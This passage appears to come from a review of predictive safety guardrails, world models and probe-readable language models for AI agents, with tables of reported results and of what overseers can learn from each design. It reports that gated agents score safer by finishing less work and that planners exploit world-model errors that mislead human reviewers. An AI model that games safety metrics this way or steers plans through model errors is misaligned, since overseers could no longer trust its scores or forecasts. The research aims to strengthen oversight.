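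Training a model to predict screens does not necessarily make it better at recognizing danger. One model that predates SeerGuard's was trained only to predict screens. It answered 71% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, up from 70% for the model it started from, but its F1 score for picking out unsafe recordings was lower (0.59 against 0.67). SeerGuard's model, which also trained on safety data, answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 83% for people, and had an F1 score of 0.72. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a similar guardrail for agents that operate computers, attributes that guardrail's failures to weak reasoning and gaps in the written safety policy.

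In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for such a guardrail to work: the forecast has to enter the decision, it has to be reliable, and the agent has to act on its content. To test the first, they compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose every eligible action had to pass a forecast-based gate. The table compares the agents without forecasts to those with the gate. Its first two columns are scores out of 100 for digital office work.

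| Agent | Keeping to safety rules | Completing the work | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer in office work but clearly helped only one in household tasks. The gate also used about six times as many tokens in office work and three times as many in household tasks.

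Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. Agents asked for one in 25 to 47% of office tasks and usually changed their action afterwards, but the change improved safety in at most a fifth of cases. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) had already found that agents rarely consult a world model and sometimes misread its output.

Zhao and colleagues tested the reliability of seven predictors on recorded tasks. Overall accuracy was often high even when the predictors missed many of the risky actions. This happens easily when risky actions are rare. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Several predictors were also much worse at finding risks beyond the next action, where a forecast should be most useful.

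The test of the third condition is the most worrying for oversight. Zhao and colleagues kept the gate for Qwen3.5-27B but replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. The model's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell by 10 points. With inverted forecasts, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent can break fewer rules by getting less done, so a better safety score doesn't show that the forecasts were used.

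They also ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, because later actions still broke the rules. In one recorded task, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks. A human overseer could easily make the same mistake after seeing a reassuring predicted picture.

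*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to reading latents. A robot policy proposes several movements, and a frozen Dreamer-style model computes a latent rollout for each. A vision-language model trained to read these latents describes each outcome in words and picks the movement that suits the request, such as grasping a mug by its handle before serving it to a guest. This improved the original policy by over 30% and worked better than giving the language model images decoded from the same rollouts. The descriptions are a reporter's answers in the ELK sense, so they can help choose a grasp and still omit something that the training descriptions never covered.

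Comparing more plans also makes it more likely that the planner will choose one because of a model error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Under a looser definition, an agent can avoid the problem by planning only up to a limited horizon. A person who reads the chosen plan gets the same wrong forecast that the planner used, so they need some other source of knowledge to reject it.

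### Keeping a language model readable

Optimizing a model against a readout can make the readout less informative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) instead used facts about the input text as training targets for a language model, much as a grounding loss uses measured quantities. Alongside its ordinary training, the model was trained so that small linear heads could recover chosen words from its internal state. In the small language model Pythia-160M, this raised the prediction loss by 0.010 nats for 64 words (indistinguishable from zero) and by 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words. New probes then separated words that were present from absent ones with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads (0.5 is chance). Words outside the chosen list became no easier to read, and the benefit faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads.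 Replacing the readable state barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model stored the words without necessarily using them.

### What each constraint lets an overseer answer

The table assumes that each method works as its designers intend.

| Constraint | Question an overseer can answer | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | What will the camera show after this plan? | Is there harm that the camera won't show, or that the decoder blurs or leaves out? |
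| Reconstruction of extra sensors | What would an infrared or touch sensor probably register? | Does the forecast rest on evidence from this scene, or on what usually happens? |
| Grounding loss | What value does a listed quantity have at each step? | What happens to unlisted things, and does the planner use the listed ones? |
| Concept bottleneck | Which named facts will change? With written rules, why? | Does a value carry hidden information, and does it follow the fact or only its appearance? |
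| Object slots | Which visible objects will move, and will an unexpected one appear? | Is it still the same object, and is it intact? |
| Regularizer with an identifiability guarantee | Which separate factor behind the image will change? | What does that factor mean, and what will change without affecting the image? |
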